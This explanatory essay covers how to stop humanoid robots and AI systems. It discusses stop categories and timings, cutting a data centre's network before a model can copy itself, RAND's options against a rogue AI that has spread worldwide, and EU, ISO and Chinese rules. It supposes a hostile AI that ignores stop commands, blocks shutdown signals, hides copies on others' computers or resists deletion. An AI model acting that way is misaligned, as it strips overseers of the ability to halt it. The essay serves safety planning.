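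Cutting the power makes a two-legged robot fall over. Like a standing person, it has a high centre of gravity above two small feet, and it stays up only because its motors constantly correct its balance. In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans, the technology chief of FORT Robotics, warns that the fall could be more dangerous than whatever made someone press the stop button. His example is a robot weighing 150 pounds (68 kilograms). If its centre of gravity dropped by 80 centimetres, the robot would hit the floor with about as much energy as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from more than five metres.

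The Siemens engineers who tested a Unitree G1 humanoid therefore gave it a different kind of stop. When someone crosses a light beam or presses the emergency button, a safety computer sends the robot a wireless command to stand still and keep its balance. The engineers think this is closest to a category 1 stop, but they haven't confirmed whether or when the power goes off, and if it stays on, the stop is category 2.

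A balanced stop also takes time. A robot with both feet on the ground can halt quickly, but one in the middle of a step usually has to put its foot down first. If it brakes too hard, it can fall over. The engineers measured 0.3 to 1 second for the movement alone, and about 1.1 seconds in the worst case including the sensors and the wireless link. The safety standard assumes a person walks at 1.6 metres a second, so the light beam would need to be about 1.8 metres from the robot. The 1.1-second figure is for a normal wireless delay. With the longest delay the system allows before the robot stops by itself, the total is nearly 1.3 seconds and the distance about two metres. Both distances would need to be longer if the robot was walking towards the person.

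A controlled stop has a more serious weakness against a hostile machine, because it relies on the robot's own software to carry it out. The engineers could certify the sensors and the safety computer by established methods, but not the last step, where the G1's balancing program receives the command. They were concerned with accidental failure, but a superintelligence that controlled that program could ignore the command.

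Cutting a humanoid robot's power works regardless of what its software does, but it can make the robot fall. A fall is bad when a careless worker has walked in front of the robot, but good if the robot is attacking people. A humanoid should therefore have both a controlled stop and, in case that fails, a power cut that its software cannot override.

Someone still has to be able to use the off switch. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, a manual for the company's RBQ legged robot, shows an emergency button on the robot's rear. Reaching behind an armoured robot that was fighting back would be dangerous. A radio-controlled power cut would be safer to use, but the robot could block the signal. Designers could make the motors lose power whenever the signal disappeared, but then an ordinary network failure would make every robot in the building fall over.

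Even if nobody could reach either switch, a robot with today's batteries would stop within hours unless something recharged it.

### Stopping the computer

Switching off the robot's body would not stop a mind running in a data centre. In 1951 Alan Turing suggested that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Cutting the power to a data centre means shutting down its generators as well as the mains supply. An operator today can also end the program or disconnect it from the network.

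An operator would be sensible to cut the network connection first, so that the program could not copy itself elsewhere. The time available to do this depends on the program's size. Copying an emulated human brain over a 100-gigabit connection would take more than a day, but an AI model that fits in one terabyte could be copied in 80 seconds. In this respect, an upload would be much easier to contain than an AI.

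Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres at once. While one company controls every copy, it can switch the model off without much difficulty by giving all its data centres the same order. This would be much harder if the AI had copied itself onto computers whose owners didn't know it was there.

People would also need to know which AI to stop. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the American president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to work out who was responsible, because the answer would shape how other countries responded.

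Unlike killing a person, switching off a program can be temporary if the operator saves the program's state. Wrongly switching it off then does much less harm, which changes the result of the off-switch game. Suppose the owner always discovers within a week that she has blocked a good action, and the action is still worth 9 when it goes ahead. Letting her decide is then worth 6 − 4.6e, where e is the probability that she is wrong, and the robot does better by acting unasked only if e is above 87%.

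An upload would likewise have much less reason to resist a pause than a deletion, if it trusted the operator to restart it. A reliable promise to restart it might therefore improve safety, and would be kinder to Anna.

### Stopping it everywhere

If a hostile AI had already spread around the world, switching off a few data centres would not stop it. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) assesses three more drastic measures: nuclear explosions in space, shutting down the internet, and releasing other AI programs to fight the hostile one. He chose options with potentially global reach that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice.

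A nuclear weapon exploded high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in wires and circuits below. At full strength, the pulse could produce 500 volts in a piece of metal one centimetre long, enough to destroy small electronic components. But the pulse is that strong only over a fairly small area. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States with a strong pulse, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The explosions would have to be spaced out over time, because the atmosphere needs to recover after each one.

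The pulse might also fail to disable the AI's computers. A windowless building with metal walls would reduce its strength tenfold, and large data centres may offer similar protection. The electricity grid is more exposed, so the attack could leave people without power while the AI's computers survived. Vermeer mentions shielded robots as one way an AI might survive largely unharmed. Here a durable body would help the AI, though its electrical shielding would matter more than its armour. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and fire back.

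Shutting down the internet could prevent the AI's copies from spreading or working together, though it would not destroy the AI. One method is to attack the system that directs data between networks. To do this, the American government would need to control nearly all the largest network companies at once, and most of them are probably based abroad. Another method is to disable the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine of them are based in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day, once stored copies of the addresses expired. But the system exists mainly for people's convenience, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

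People could also cut the physical connections. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks meet, and more than 600 active or planned submarine cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private links would still carry some.

An internet shutdown would do enormous harm, because banking, traffic control, emergency services, armed forces and much of industry rely on the network. People would also have to organise the hunt for the remaining copies without it.

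The last option is to attack the AI with other software. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves onto the computers the AI was using and waste their processing power. He also considers "hunter/killer" AI, which would find the hostile AI's copies and delete them. Such programs could have whole data centres to run on, while the AI might have to steal its computing power. The danger is that they could escape human control too. A built-in off switch would help, but the hostile AI might discover it and use it against them.

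Vermeer thinks the third option is more likely to work than the others, but calls it highly speculative. He concludes that there is probably no reliable way to defeat an AI that has already spread worldwide with existing tools, so governments should concentrate on prevention and plan together how they would respond.

That conclusion is reasonable for the situation he describes, in which the AI can already survive without people to maintain it. No AI can do that now. He also deliberately leaves out local measures, and says that cutting power to a group of data centres or a region would probably be better than a pulse if people knew where the target was. His pessimism about the worst case is therefore a strong reason to act early, but it does not show that an early shutdown would fail.

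### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes close to requiring an off switch. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use, and to intervene or halt it safely with a stop button or a similar procedure. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed it. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

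The duty will not apply directly to most robots even then, because they count as machinery. *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) recounts how a dispute over industrial AI nearly wrecked the negotiations. The European Parliament wanted to exempt several kinds of regulated product from the Act, arguing that other safety laws already covered them. The final agreement exempted machinery. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that manufacturers should not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

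The Machinery Regulation, which is set to apply from 20 January 2027, requires emergency stops on most machines. It also covers software that performs a safety function, according to IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes*. But the regulation has no equivalent of the AI Act's detailed rules, and the European Commission has until August 2028 to add them. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises this gap, giving the example of a forklift truck whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person and leaves no record of why. A humanoid robot sold in Europe in 2027 would therefore probably need a stop button, but no AI-specific law would require its maker to show that people could oversee the mind controlling it.

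The stop button also needs a technical standard designed for a machine that can fall over. Existing standards have gaps, according to BSI, the British standards body. The standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't cover factories. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a new one, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that could become unstable without power. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and hope to publish it around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). Compliance will be voluntary, though customers and regulators may insist on it.

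The draft ISO describes excludes military robots and robots in homes and public places. It also excludes any robot whose speed and direction an operator fully controls, for example by human remote control. That exclusion might apply to a robot steered by an upload in a data centre, if the upload counted as a human operator.

China is moving at a similar pace but intends to make its standards compulsory. 72news.ru's *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (2026) reports that the industry ministry has proposed nine mandatory standards for humanoids, including the one on ethics, and allowed 18 months to develop each. They would be ready around mid-2028 if work began at once. The ethics proposal would also require each robot to have a unique, tamper-proof identifier, which could help the authorities work out which machine to stop.

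These rules would make ordinary accidents less likely, but they were not written to deal with a hostile superintelligence. ISO's draft covers a robot's intended use and the misuse its manufacturer could reasonably foresee. The failure rate of one in 15,500 years for a conventional emergency stop is based on parts failing by chance, so it would mean very little if the machine were trying to make them fail.
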